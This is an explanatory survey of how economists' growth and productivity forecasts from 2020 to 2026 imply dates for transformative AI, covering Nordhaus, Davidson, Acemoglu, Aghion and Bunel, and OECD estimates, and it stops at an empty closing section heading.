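# Economists' expectations for the timing of transformative AI, 2020 to 2026

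## What a growth forecast says about the arrival of transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that sets off a change in the economy and society about as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Holden Karnofsky gave this definition in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). His colleague Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (2019) that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it.

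According to Tom Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), the world economy took hundreds of years to double in size until about 1700. By 1900 it was doubling every 20 to 30 years, and it has kept roughly that pace since, growing about 3% a year. Davidson defined explosive growth as another tenfold acceleration, to 30% a year, at which output would double every two to three years. Another Open Philanthropy researcher, Ajeya Cotra, defined transformative AI as AI that pushes the world economy to 20–30% growth a year. If AI upended science or war but growth rose only to 5%, it could meet Karnofsky's definition but not Cotra's. But economists forecast growth, so most of what they have published on the subject uses growth as the measure.

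Economists seldom forecast the arrival of transformative AI itself. In September 2025 the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) held a conference at Stanford on the economics of transformative AI. According to Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, the organisers asked participants to assume that the technology exists and work out what follows for their own field. In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, the same three economists list nine "Grand Challenges" for the field, from growth to transition dynamics, but the date of arrival is not among them. To show that the work was urgent, Anton Korinek, in NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, cited dates from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and from the heads of two AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Economists' expectations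 for the timing of transformative AI therefore have to be inferred from their figures for growth and productivity.

### The measures and the arithmetic

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services an economy produces in a year. It grows when people work more hours or when each hour yields more. Output per hour worked is labour productivity. This in turn can rise because workers have more equipment, or because the same workers and equipment produce more than before. Economists isolate the second cause with total factor productivity (TFP), output per combined unit of labour and capital. The standard decomposition is:

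growth of GDP = growth of TFP + α × growth of capital + (1 − α) × growth of hours

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, roughly a third. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) gives baseline growth rates for the United States in 2025 of about 2.4% a year for GDP, 1.9% for labour productivity and 1.0% for TFP.

AI can enter this sum in two ways. *AI and the Economy* (2026) distinguishes AI as added capital, which raises output without changing TFP, from AI that raises TFP, so that the same capital and labour produce more. A boom in data-centre building can raise GDP through the first route alone. The routes also interact, because higher TFP makes further investment worthwhile. With α at a third, a rise in TFP eventually raises labour productivity by about 1.5 times as much. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), a survey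 of published estimates, the economist Tom Cunningham quotes a forecast that shows this effect. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, forecasts that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to American TFP growth, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. Both ranges express the same forecast, though a careless comparison could treat them as separate forecasts.

Because growth compounds, output that multiplies by M over n years grows at a yearly rate of M^(1/n) − 1. Output that doubles in 15 years grows 4.7% a year, faster than the American average of about 4.1% in the boom of 1951 to 1973. Output that rises tenfold in 15 years grows 16.6% a year. At 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth, output would rise about fiftyfold in 15 years.

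Economists usually state AI's effect as percentage points added to yearly growth. The table below shows how such additions change the size of an economy that starts at 100 and would otherwise grow 2% a year.

| Added growth per year | Growth rate | Output after ten years | Gain over the 2% path | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 122 | – | 35 years |
| 0.07 points | 2.07% | 123 | 0.7% | 34 years |
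| 0.5 points | 2.5% | 128 | 5% | 28 years |
| 1.5 points | 3.5% | 141 | 16% | 20 years |
| 10 points | 12% | 311 | 155% | 6 years |

The smallest addition in the table is the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate for TFP, which would be too small to notice without statistical analysis. The additions in the middle of the table can be compared with the effects of earlier general-purpose technologies. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), puts the boost from those technologies at 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year for a decade or two. An AI boom at the top of that range would be a large event in economic history, but growth would still be only about a ninth of the explosive rate. Even ten extra points would leave growth well short of that rate.

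### A higher level or a faster rate

A growth figure for one decade does not show what will happen in the next. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) use the light bulb as an example in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*. As workplaces installed light bulbs, people saw better and had fewer accidents, so output per hour rose. Once the market was saturated, output per hour stayed at its higher level, but its growth returned to the old rate.

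The electric dynamo raised growth for longer than the light bulb did. It was a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the whole economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions, so it raises growth repeatedly. The compound microscope made research itself more efficient, which raises growth for longer still. Baily and his co-authors found "substantial evidence" that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, shares the features of both the dynamo and the microscope. In the journal version, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026), they called the evidence "suggestive".

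In *Machines of mind*, Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) compared a one-time productivity gain from AI with a lasting rise in growth. They assumed that generative AI makes people who do cognitive work 30% more productive and that such work makes up 60% of the economy. This gives a gain of 18% (0.3 × 0.6), which they spread over ten years. Without AI, productivity growing at about 1.5% a year would be a third higher after 20 years. With the one-time gain, it would be nearly 60% higher. If AI also speeds up invention and so adds a lasting percentage point to the growth rate, output would nearly double.

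Over the first decade, the one-time gain looks larger than the effect of permanently faster growth. It adds 1.7 points a year while it lasts, and a permanent extra point of growth would take about 17 years to add as much. So a ten-year forecast alone does not show which of the two the forecaster expects.

Converting a forecast of the total gain in GDP into a yearly growth rate also requires an assumption about how long the gain takes. Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that generative AI could raise world GDP by 7%. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) spreads a gain of that size over ten years, which is 0.68% a year, and then returns growth to its historical trend in 2036. The yearly rate would be about half as large if the gain took twenty years.

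### Two beliefs in one number

Every forecast of AI's effect on growth combines a belief about how capable AI will be by some date with a belief about how AI that capable would affect the economy. Davidson estimated the two separately. He gave more than a 30% chance that human-level AI arrives in time for growth to reach 30% a year by 2100, and more than a one-in-three chance that explosive growth follows if it does. Multiplying these gives his overall estimate of at least 10%. A reader can't tell from the 10% alone how much of his doubt is about when human-level AI will arrive and how much is about whether it would lead to explosive growth.

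Two people who both expect AI that can do all cognitive work can still differ tenfold on how much it will add to growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports an illustrative calculation in which replacing that work, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, raises GDP by only 19%, because the tasks AI cannot do become bottlenecks that limit total output. Spread over twenty years, that adds 0.9 percentage points to growth each year. Amodei expects that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15% a year, according to OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, which would add 8 to 13 points in an economy now growing at 2%. He may well have more capable AI in mind, but a different view of bottlenecks would be enough to explain the gap.

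Economists disagree about which belief causes more of the spread in growth forecasts. Cunningham attributes it mainly to different beliefs about the future pace of AI progress. Karger and colleagues asked forecasters about AI capability and its economic effects separately, and found that the forecasters disagreed more about the effects.

A conditional forecast estimates growth on the assumption that AI reaches a stated level, so it reflects only the forecaster's belief about how such AI would affect growth. An unconditional forecast combines that belief with one about whether AI will reach that level, which can hide a lot. Suppose an economist sees a 10% chance of AI that raises growth to 12% a year, and otherwise expects 2%. Her average forecast is 3%. Her median forecast, the rate she thinks growth is as likely to exceed as to fall short of, is 2%, the same as if she thought transformative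 AI was impossible. A median forecast of ordinary growth in the late 2040s therefore shows that the forecaster thinks explosive growth by then is less likely than not, but not how much less likely.

### Why productivity statistics lag behind technology

Capable AI and fast growth need not arrive together, and economists who expect a long gap usually draw on the history of electricity and computers. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as a source of power in the American economy until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*. David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) shows that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for some three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Over those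 ten years electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half to nearly 80%. Owners had found it unprofitable to scrap serviceable plants built for steam or water power, and often just added electric motors to the old equipment. The large gains came with new single-storey factories, where each machine had its own motor and materials could move through in a line. David and Wright also credit changes in the labour market after mass immigration from Europe ended, so electricity does not explain the whole surge. Computers followed a similar pattern, with the microprocessor dating from 1971 but the economist Robert Solow still remarking in the late 1980s that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth then averaged over 2.8% a year in the decade to 2005, before slowing by half, according to MIT Work of the Future (2020).

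Part of the delay is an accounting effect that Syverson and two co-authors named the productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts a new technology has to retrain staff and redesign its processes. That work is an investment, but national accounts record its cost and omit most of what it builds, so measured productivity is at first too low. Later this unrecorded capital helps the firm produce more, and measured productivity is too high. In his Economic Innovation Group essay, Syverson warns that the first phase can last well beyond a decade. GDP also measures some things poorly, including free digital services and improvements in quality. Agrawal and colleagues report that the economists Coyle and Poquiz, in a paper for the Stanford conference, expect these gaps to hide much of what AI does.

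The lag before productivity surged was about 37 years for electricity, counted from the first power station to the 1920s surge, and about 24 years for the microprocessor. A lag of 24 years from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 would end in 2046. Two cases are weak evidence for a rule, and the second lag was much shorter than the first. But an economist who expects a similar lag for AI can consistently forecast very capable AI by 2030 and ordinary growth well into the 2040s.

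### The kinds of evidence

Cunningham tabulates fourteen forecasts published between March 2023 and September 2025. They range from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points a year to a model in which the world economy grows by 30% a year. The table mixes TFP, labour productivity and GDP, but converting them to a common unit would not close the gap, and differences in method explain more of it.

Growth theorists work out what would follow if AI could replace human labour, and at what point bottlenecks would stop it. They derive conditions for explosive growth but rarely a date. Economists who make task-based estimates multiply the share of work AI can do by the cost savings on that work. They mostly assume AI's abilities at the time of writing or limited progress, so their estimates are low and of little use for judging later systems. The largest estimates come from growth models in which AI takes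 over more and more work. In some of these models, the modeller assumes the year of full automation, so it should not be read as a finding.

Opinion polls record whether economists agree with a statement, such as one that AI will raise growth substantially. They show the direction of the expected effect and economists' confidence in it, but seldom its size. Numerical surveys collect forecasts of growth rates in named years, and the more careful ones also include questions about AI's capability. Institutions plan with the baseline forecasts of banks, budget offices and international bodies. Each of these forecasts is a single central path, so a small chance of explosive growth has little or no visible effect on it. Productivity data cover only what has already happened and are subject to the J-curve. Wagers and market prices are useful because people lose money if they are wrong, but a wager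 may reflect the views of only two people, and interest rates move for many reasons besides AI.

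## Growth theory and expert reviews before ChatGPT, 2020 to 2022

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, most economists had published nothing on whether AI could make growth explosive. The few who had were mainly growth theorists. The best known was William Nordhaus of Yale, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for his work on climate change. Unusually, he attached dates to his answer.

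### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) examined the idea of a singularity, in which progress in computing eventually makes economic growth keep accelerating. He had circulated drafts since 2015, so his evidence is older than the publication date suggests. He dated the singularity to the year in which annual growth passes 20%, below the 30% that usually defines explosive growth.

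Cheaper computing alone does not produce this result. The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014, but economic growth did not take off. Production also needs labour, energy and materials, so the outcome depends on how easily firms can substitute computing for them, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity between computing and labour is above one, a 1% fall in computing's relative price raises its use relative to labour by more than 1%, and computing takes a growing share of firms' costs. If it is below one, that share shrinks as computing gets cheaper, and further progress in computing eventually stops adding to growth.

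In Nordhaus's model, firms produce output Y from labour L and information capital K, whose efficiency A improves at a constant rate h:

growth of Y = α × (growth of A + growth of K) + (1 − α) × growth of L

With an elasticity above one, capital's share of income, α, rises towards 1 and labour drops out of the equation, so output becomes Y = cAK, where c is a constant. If people invest a fraction s of output, capital grows at the rate sY/K = scA. Output then grows at h + scA, where h is the growth rate of A. Because A keeps rising, output growth rises without limit, even though the pace of innovation, h, never changes.

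Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, a fixed workforce and capital that becomes 10% more efficient every year. After about 70 years, growth exceeded the range of his chart. Wages also soared, because output grew faster than labour's share of it shrank.

He then looked for signs of this process in American data. The results below come from his 2017 revision, which has the same six supply-side tests as the published article.

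| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result and implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one | Close to one, and not reliably different from it | Ambiguous |
| Accelerating productivity | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Failed |
| Rising capital share of income | Up by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Passed: about 2100, give or take 20 years |
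| Capital growing ever faster than output | The ratio of capital to output had drifted down since 1960 | Failed |
| Information capital rising as a share of all capital | Rising, mainly through software and other intellectual property | Passed: more than 100 years away |
| Fast productivity growth outside the computing industries, which would reveal gains that official statistics miss | No broad acceleration | Failed |

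Both dates are simple extrapolations. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year once capital receives about 80% of income, and at the recent pace capital's share would reach that level around 2100. (Nordhaus's summary table gives 100 years, which would be closer to 2117.) Information capital was further from its threshold. According to Nordhaus's 2015 draft, software rose from almost nothing in 1960 to 1.6% of private capital in 2012, while information-processing equipment fell from 4.5% in 1990 to 3.7%. Nordhaus called such projections primitive, and in the published article he said his conclusion, that the singularity is not near, was tentative.

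He also tested whether consumers might speed up growth by shifting their spending towards the goods that improve fastest. They had instead shifted slightly away from those goods, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Even a strong shift towards them could only raise overall growth to the rate of the fastest-improving industry.

Some of Nordhaus's tests for a singularity are weaker than they look. One possible sign of a singularity is productivity growth missing from the statistics, and the 2015 draft estimates how large that gap could be. Consumers' purchases of information technology were about 2.5% of GDP. Nordhaus assumed that the statistics understate productivity growth in those products by 10 percentage points a year, and calculated that this lowers the national figure by 0.025 points. The correct result is 0.25 points (10% of 2.5%), which would be a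 large error compared with measured TFP growth of 1.0%, but far too small to conceal a singularity.

The ratio of capital to output is also a doubtful sign of explosive growth, because such growth could raise or lower it. For example, the ratio falls if each machine produces ever more. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which updates several of Nordhaus's indicators every month, leaves the ratio out for this reason.

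A broader objection is that the tests extrapolate from how firms used computers up to about 2014. A commenter in the forum thread *Are we approaching the singularity?* complained that the tests use a small amount of fairly short-term data. If a new kind of AI made it much easier to replace workers, the elasticity would change, and past trends in capital's share would be a poor guide to when a takeoff would happen. Nordhaus's result is therefore good evidence that no takeoff was under way in the mid-2010s, but much weaker evidence about whether one will be under way in 2050.

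### Automating production and research

Nordhaus's model has only one kind of labour, which capital can replace more or less easily. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones instead divide work into tasks. They treat AI as a continuation of the automation that began with textile looms and steam engines, and ask what happens when automation reaches the last tasks.

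If machines do all the work of producing goods, output grows in proportion to the stock of machines, and part of that output can be used to build more machines. As long as technology keeps improving, the growth rate rises without limit, as in Nordhaus's extreme case. Automating research has a stronger effect, because better technology raises output, which allows more machines to be built, and these machines do more research that improves technology further. The number of human researchers no longer limits the process. Unless new ideas become harder to find very quickly, output in such a model reaches infinity on a finite date. No real economy could do that, so something outside the model would have to limit growth first.

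The same theory also implies a strong limit on growth. The economist William Baumol had observed that some services hardly improve. A string quartet, for example, needs as many players and minutes as it did two centuries ago. As other things become cheap, people spend a growing share of their money on the services that don't. Aghion and colleagues apply this to automation and conclude that work that is "essential and yet hard to improve" may limit growth. If a machine did 95% of research tasks a million times faster, the other 5% would still limit the pace of research.

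This brake also makes Nordhaus's tests harder to interpret. Automation raises capital's share of income by giving capital more tasks, but lowers it by making those tasks cheap. The two effects can roughly cancel out. Aghion and his co-authors used this to explain how a century of automation could coexist with steady growth and a fairly stable capital share. So an economy could automate a great deal of work before either indicator moved much.

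Their chapter gives conditions for faster growth but no date. Charles Jones still makes both parts of the argument in his later *AI and Our Economic Future*. He calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will accelerate growth, but expects weak links to slow the acceleration.

### Davidson's report

Davidson's colleague Cotra had estimated a chance of about 50% that transformative AI would arrive by 2050, and about 80% by 2100. Davidson (2021) concluded in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that economics gives no good reason to dismiss such estimates.

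Income per person has grown steadily at about 2% a year since 1900, but this looks like a pause in a longer acceleration. Annual growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, and only a few hundred more to reach 3%. David Roodman, also at Open Philanthropy, fitted a model to this history. According to Davidson's report, the model's median date for the first year of explosive growth is 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065.

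Davidson did not adopt Roodman's dates, because Roodman's model depends on a feedback loop that stopped working around 1880. Before then, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output. Afterwards, as incomes rose, people in rich countries had fewer children and educated them better, and growth stopped accelerating. AI that can replace researchers and other workers could restore the loop, since extra output could pay for more AI systems.

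Growth can accelerate when there are increasing returns to the inputs that output can buy. In the simplest case, output is K^a and people invest a fraction s of it, so capital grows at the rate s × K^(a − 1). Growth then slows as capital accumulates if a is below 1, and speeds up if a is above 1. In today's economy, higher output can buy more machines but does not produce more workers, which keeps the combined returns too low for acceleration. If AI systems can do the workers' jobs, higher output can buy more labour too, and the returns can become high enough for growth to accelerate.

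The same theory led Davidson to take stagnation seriously. He put about 75% on the view that steady growth in recent times ultimately came from a growing population, which supplied more and more researchers while ideas became harder to find. With population growth slowing, that view implies slower growth for the rest of the century unless AI takes over the research. Davidson therefore saw a large chance of growth below today's rate, as well as a probability of at least 10% for explosive growth by 2100.

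### What the reviewers said

Davidson thanked the economists Benjamin Jones, Charles Jones, Dietrich Vollrath and Paul Gaggl for comments. Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had written the chapter on automation with a third author. Open Philanthropy published reviews alongside the report. Benjamin Jones found the report balanced and thought-provoking.

Vollrath, a growth economist at the University of Houston, was much more sceptical than Davidson. If AI could replace humans in all tasks, he put the probability of explosive growth at about zero for world output and perhaps 20% for productivity. Davidson put it at more than one in three for output. Both estimates assumed that such AI existed, so the disagreement was not about when it would arrive.

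Vollrath's first reason was that people would work less. If productivity grew 30% a year and a third of that reached wages, pay would double about every seven years, and someone who started work at 21 would earn about four times as much by 35, even without a promotion. Many people would retire early or cut their hours, as people in rich countries have already done to a lesser degree, so output would grow far more slowly than productivity.

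Vollrath's other reason was a version of Baumol's argument. If productivity doubles every year for one product and never rises for another, and people want some of both, spending shifts towards the second product and overall productivity growth falls towards zero. For example, people who can afford ten refrigerators buy one and spend money on a holiday instead. Davidson replied that average world income was about a sixth of the American level, so output could grow sixfold just from the world catching up. Vollrath accepted that this could delay the effect, perhaps by as much as a century, but noted that growth of 30% a year would reach that limit quickly.

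He also disliked extrapolating from long-run history. His example was his daughter, who tripled her weight in her first year and at that rate would have weighed 2.7 billion pounds at 18. But he agreed with Davidson that using AI in research was the most promising route to faster growth. If the number of AI researchers grew 20% a year, while the human research workforce could grow only 2%, productivity growth could rise about tenfold, even as ideas got harder to find.

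Gaggl, of the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, thought explosive growth was possible for a few decades, though he gave no number, and questioned how long it could last. He took the yearly rise in Bill Gates's fortune, about $4 billion, as a rough ceiling on what one person could consume. Average output per person would reach that ceiling in about 46 years at 30% growth, compared with more than 600 years at 2%. He asked what purpose further growth would serve after that.

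### Forecasts of growth to 2100

These opinions came from a small circle of people who had already thought about AI and growth. The evidence on what other economists expected of the coming century comes from surveys by climate economists, who needed growth forecasts because the damage from carbon emissions depends on how rich the future will be. Such surveys were rare. *Expert Elicitation of Long Run Economic Growth*, a 2013 presentation of plans for a new one, lists a single predecessor, an unpublished survey that Nordhaus sent to seven experts in 1995. Climate research remained the main reason to conduct them. *The Social Cost of Carbon* includes a later growth survey and uses it to estimate the harm from emissions.

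Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and Nordhaus published the results of the new survey in 2018. Davidson reports that, on average, the experts forecast that world output per person would grow 2.1% a year until 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Each expert was at least 90% sure that growth would average less than 5%. If their uncertainty followed a normal distribution, as their answers suggested, they gave explosive growth far less than a 1% chance.

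However, the organisers showed the experts growth data for 1900 to 2000 and did not mention the earlier acceleration in growth or advanced AI. They also did not ask about outcomes with less than a 10% chance. The experts rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10. Their answers are a fair record of what economists expected when nobody raised the subject of AI, rather than a considered judgement that AI would not matter.

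Because the question asks about average growth, an answer below 5% also doesn't rule out a late takeoff. If growth stayed at 2% a year for 80 years and then ran at 30% for ten, the 90-year average would be 4.8%, still below the 5% that every expert was confident growth would not exceed.

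## Estimates built up from the tasks AI can do

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, researchers ran experiments on how much faster people work with such tools. Economists could then use measurements of particular jobs to estimate AI's effect, without assuming that machines would one day do everything. Most of the modest forecasts published since 2023 take this approach.

### Hulten's theorem

Task-based estimates rest on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When one activity becomes cheaper, productivity in the whole economy rises by the saving on that activity times the activity's share of the economy. For AI, this gives:

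TFP gain = share of GDP that comes from the tasks AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

Suppose bookkeeping makes up 2% of an economy's costs and becomes 10% cheaper. The economy can produce the same goods with 0.2% fewer resources (2% times 10%). Firms will buy more bookkeeping, and some bookkeepers will change jobs. But if markets work reasonably well and the change is small, these reactions add almost nothing to the total, so an economist doesn't have to predict them. If the change is large, they can matter a lot, and multiplying the two percentages gives only a rough guide.

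The formula can also be used to check bold forecasts quickly. To raise productivity by 10% in a decade, AI would have to cut the cost of, for example, 40% of the economy's work by a quarter.

### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known estimate of this kind is in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. The paper applies the formula to the United States over ten years, taking its four inputs from other researchers' data.

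Acemoglu began with the share of work that AI could affect. Eloundou and colleagues had asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, to rate more than 19,000 tasks from an American database of occupations. Acemoglu counted a task as exposed if AI could affect more than half of its activities. Weighting occupations by their total wages, he found that exposed tasks make up 20% of the economy.

Firms will not use AI for a task if it costs more than it saves. Acemoglu had only one estimate of how often AI would be worth the cost. It came from Svanberg and colleagues, who found that automation would be worthwhile for 23% of the tasks exposed to computer vision, the analysis of images by computer. Acemoglu applied that percentage to every kind of AI, but acknowledged that the true figure for language models could be different.

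He estimated the saving in labour costs at 27%, the average from two experiments. In one, people who used ChatGPT for short writing tasks finished 40% faster. In the other, customer service staff with an AI assistant resolved queries about 14% faster. He left out a third experiment, in which programmers finished 55.8% faster, because their task was unusually well suited to the tool. Labour accounts for only 53.5% of costs in the industries where exposed tasks are common, so the saving in total costs is smaller than the saving in labour costs.

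The whole calculation is:

- share of the economy affected: 0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046, or 4.6%
- saving in total cost: 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.144, or 14.4%
- TFP gain over ten years: 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66%

This is just under 0.07 percentage points a year. Including the programmers raises the ten-year gain to 0.89%, and assuming that AI is profitable for 30% of exposed tasks instead of 23% raises it to roughly the same figure. To convert TFP to GDP, Acemoglu assumed that firms invest more as productivity rises, which gives a GDP gain of 1.16% over the decade. With a stronger investment response, the gain is at most about 1.56%.

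Many accounts give Acemoglu's TFP estimate as 0.71%, including AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). That number comes from his April 2024 draft, which Cunningham quotes. The later NBER working paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, and the journal article both give 0.66%. The difference seems to come entirely from labour's share of costs, since the same multiplication gives 0.71% with a share of 0.57 instead of 0.535.

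Acemoglu thought even 0.66% was probably too high, because the experiments covered work that AI learns easily. It is fairly clear whether a computer has transcribed a recording or classified a document correctly. Diagnosing a patient or hiring someone depends much more on context, and success is harder to measure, so AI has to learn mostly by imitating people. Acemoglu sorted the exposed tasks with an algorithm trained on 500 hand-labelled examples, which classified about 73% as easy. For the hard ones he assumed a labour saving of 7%, half the figure for customer service. This lowered his estimate of the TFP gain to 0.53%.

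Acemoglu guessed the 7% and called his assumptions here speculative, but the figure hardly affects his result. If AI saved as much on hard tasks as on easy ones, TFP after ten years would be only 0.13% higher than he estimated. His result depends far more on his finding that AI leaves over 95% of the economy untouched, although AI Frontiers presents his dispute with more optimistic economists as largely about whether AI can master hard tasks.

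He also gave two reasons why firms might adopt AI more slowly than he assumed. Fewer than 1.5% of American businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and smaller firms, which do much of the exposed work, would probably take a long time to catch up. Reorganising work is also costly. He cited research on earlier digital technologies in which the flat part of the productivity J-curve lasts at least 20 years. If AI follows that pattern, most of the gain would come after his ten-year period.

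### How Aghion and Bunel reached ten times as much

Philippe Aghion, who had earlier co-written the chapter on automation and weak links, and Simon Bunel of the Banque de France used the same formula in *AI and Growth* (2024) and got 0.68 percentage points a year. They kept the draft's labour share of 0.57 and changed the other three inputs. In the table, these inputs change one at a time, and each change carries over to the rows below.

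| Input changed | Acemoglu's value | Aghion and Bunel's value | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.7% |
| Share of the economy exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 2.1% |
| Share of exposed tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 4.6% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 6.8% |

The change to exposure raises the estimate the most and has the weakest support. Aghion and Bunel cite two studies that rated individual tasks and found that 18.5% and 19.9% were exposed. They chose 60%, from a study of the abilities that jobs require. But a job can require abilities that AI has without AI cutting the cost of the whole job by 40%. With 20% exposure and their other two changes, the gain would be 0.23 points a year, about three times Acemoglu's estimate.

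Aghion and Bunel had a better case for changing the share of tasks worth automating. Acemoglu treats 23% as the share that firms could profitably automate within ten years. Aghion and Bunel point out that Svanberg and colleagues calculated this figure at current costs, so using it for a whole decade assumes that AI will not get cheaper. The share rises to about 50% if costs fall 22% a year, as the price of computing had been doing, and to about 80% if they halve every year. Acemoglu knew of these projections but left them out of his main estimate, because cheaper chips do not make programming and data cheaper. That is a good reason to expect costs to fall more slowly than the price of computing, but it does not justify assuming that they will stay the same.

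For labour savings, Aghion and Bunel noted that the gain for the customer service staff was 14% in the first month but settled at 25–30% after a few months. Using 25% for these staff and including the programmers gives an average labour saving of 40%.

Aghion and Bunel call 0.68 points a year their median estimate, but they calculated it from the input values they considered most reasonable. Using the lowest value they found for every input gives 0.07 points a year, and using the highest gives 1.24.

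Aghion and Bunel also made an estimate from history. Productivity growth would rise by about 0.8 percentage points a year if AI matches the effect of digital technology in the United States from the late 1990s, and by 1.3 points if it matches that of electricity in Europe in the 1920s. They assumed that the gains would lag the technology by about thirty years, as with electricity. Counting from the 1990s, when machine learning became prominent, they expected the gains to begin within a few years of 2024. Counting from ChatGPT would put the start in the early 2050s, so the historical comparison helps little with timing unless economists agree on when the technology began.

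### Adding the links between industries

Acemoglu's formula adds up savings without modelling how a gain in one industry affects the others. In *Miracle or Myth?*, the OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) first estimated the gain in each industry, then put these gains into a model of an economy in which industries buy from one another.

Links between industries can increase the total gain or reduce it. If AI makes software and accounting cheaper, every firm that buys them also saves money, which economists call the input-output multiplier. The effect that Baumol described works in the opposite direction, because the industries that improve fastest become a smaller part of the economy. Slides for a later presentation, *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2025), give the example of American computer and electronics manufacturing, where TFP rose by around 800% between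 1995 and 2007 while the industry's share of the economy fell from 2.2% to 1.7%.

In the OECD model, Baumol's effect is strongest when customers do not want much more of what AI makes cheap and workers cannot move between industries. If workers cannot leave the fast-improving industries, those industries produce far more than customers want, and prices fall so steeply that the industries' share of GDP shrinks more than it would if workers could leave.

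The OECD economists assumed that AI makes exposed tasks 30% more productive. In their low scenario, 23% of firms use AI after ten years, and its abilities match those of language models in 2023. (Acemoglu's 23% is a share of tasks.) In the high scenario, 40% of firms use AI, and developers have built more software around those models. The main estimates for the United States range from 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of TFP growth a year. The gains would be larger and more evenly spread if AI also worked with robots to help with physical tasks.

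Part of the gap with Acemoglu comes from how the two estimates convert labour savings into total cost savings. He reasoned that AI saves wages, which are about half of costs, so a 27% saving in labour became a 14.4% saving in total. The OECD economists reasoned that someone who finishes a job sooner also frees up the computer and the office, so they counted the full 30%, which alone doubles the result. Their reasoning holds if firms end up using less equipment and space per unit of output, which short experiments cannot show.

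In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) modelled three speeds of AI adoption, based on those of electricity, computers and the internet, and mobile phones. They counted only firms that use AI in their core business, ignoring occasional uses such as drafting an email. They projected that 30% to about 60% of firms in the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany would use AI in their core business by 2034, compared with 15% to 50% in France, Italy and Japan. AI would then add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan, where finance, software and professional services make up less of the economy.

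Labour productivity in the G7 grew by an average of only 0.6% a year from 2014 to 2023, according to an OECD report quoted in Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026). Gains in the upper half of the range for the United States and Britain would more than double such a rate. They would also be similar to the contribution of computers and the internet to American growth during the 1990s boom, which the G7 study estimates at 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year.

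The OECD economists have since raised their estimate for the United States. In January 2026 they presented a range of 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points of TFP growth a year, according to the American Economic Association's *AI and Productivity* (2026). The version published in May, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), covers 65 industries and again gives a maximum of 0.9 points, 50% above the top of the 2024 range. In their model, Baumol's effect stays small if customers readily switch to products that have become cheaper, or if workers and capital can move between industries.

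Trade makes each country's gains from AI less dependent on its own use of the technology. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) estimated the effect of AI on real income per person in the OECD and G20 countries. Its central scenario assumes that AI spreads about as fast as computers and the internet did, and annual growth rises by between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points, depending on the country. Countries that adopt AI slowly still benefit from cheaper imports, but they risk losing export customers to competitors that adopt it faster. Real income also depends on import and export prices, so these figures do not revise the productivity estimates.

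*GenAI, Growth, and the Multi-Sector Multipliers* (Kuusi, 2025) applied a similar model to Finland and found that AI would add less than 0.5 percentage points to annual growth in the main scenarios, and more than one point with much more automation.

### The estimates side by side

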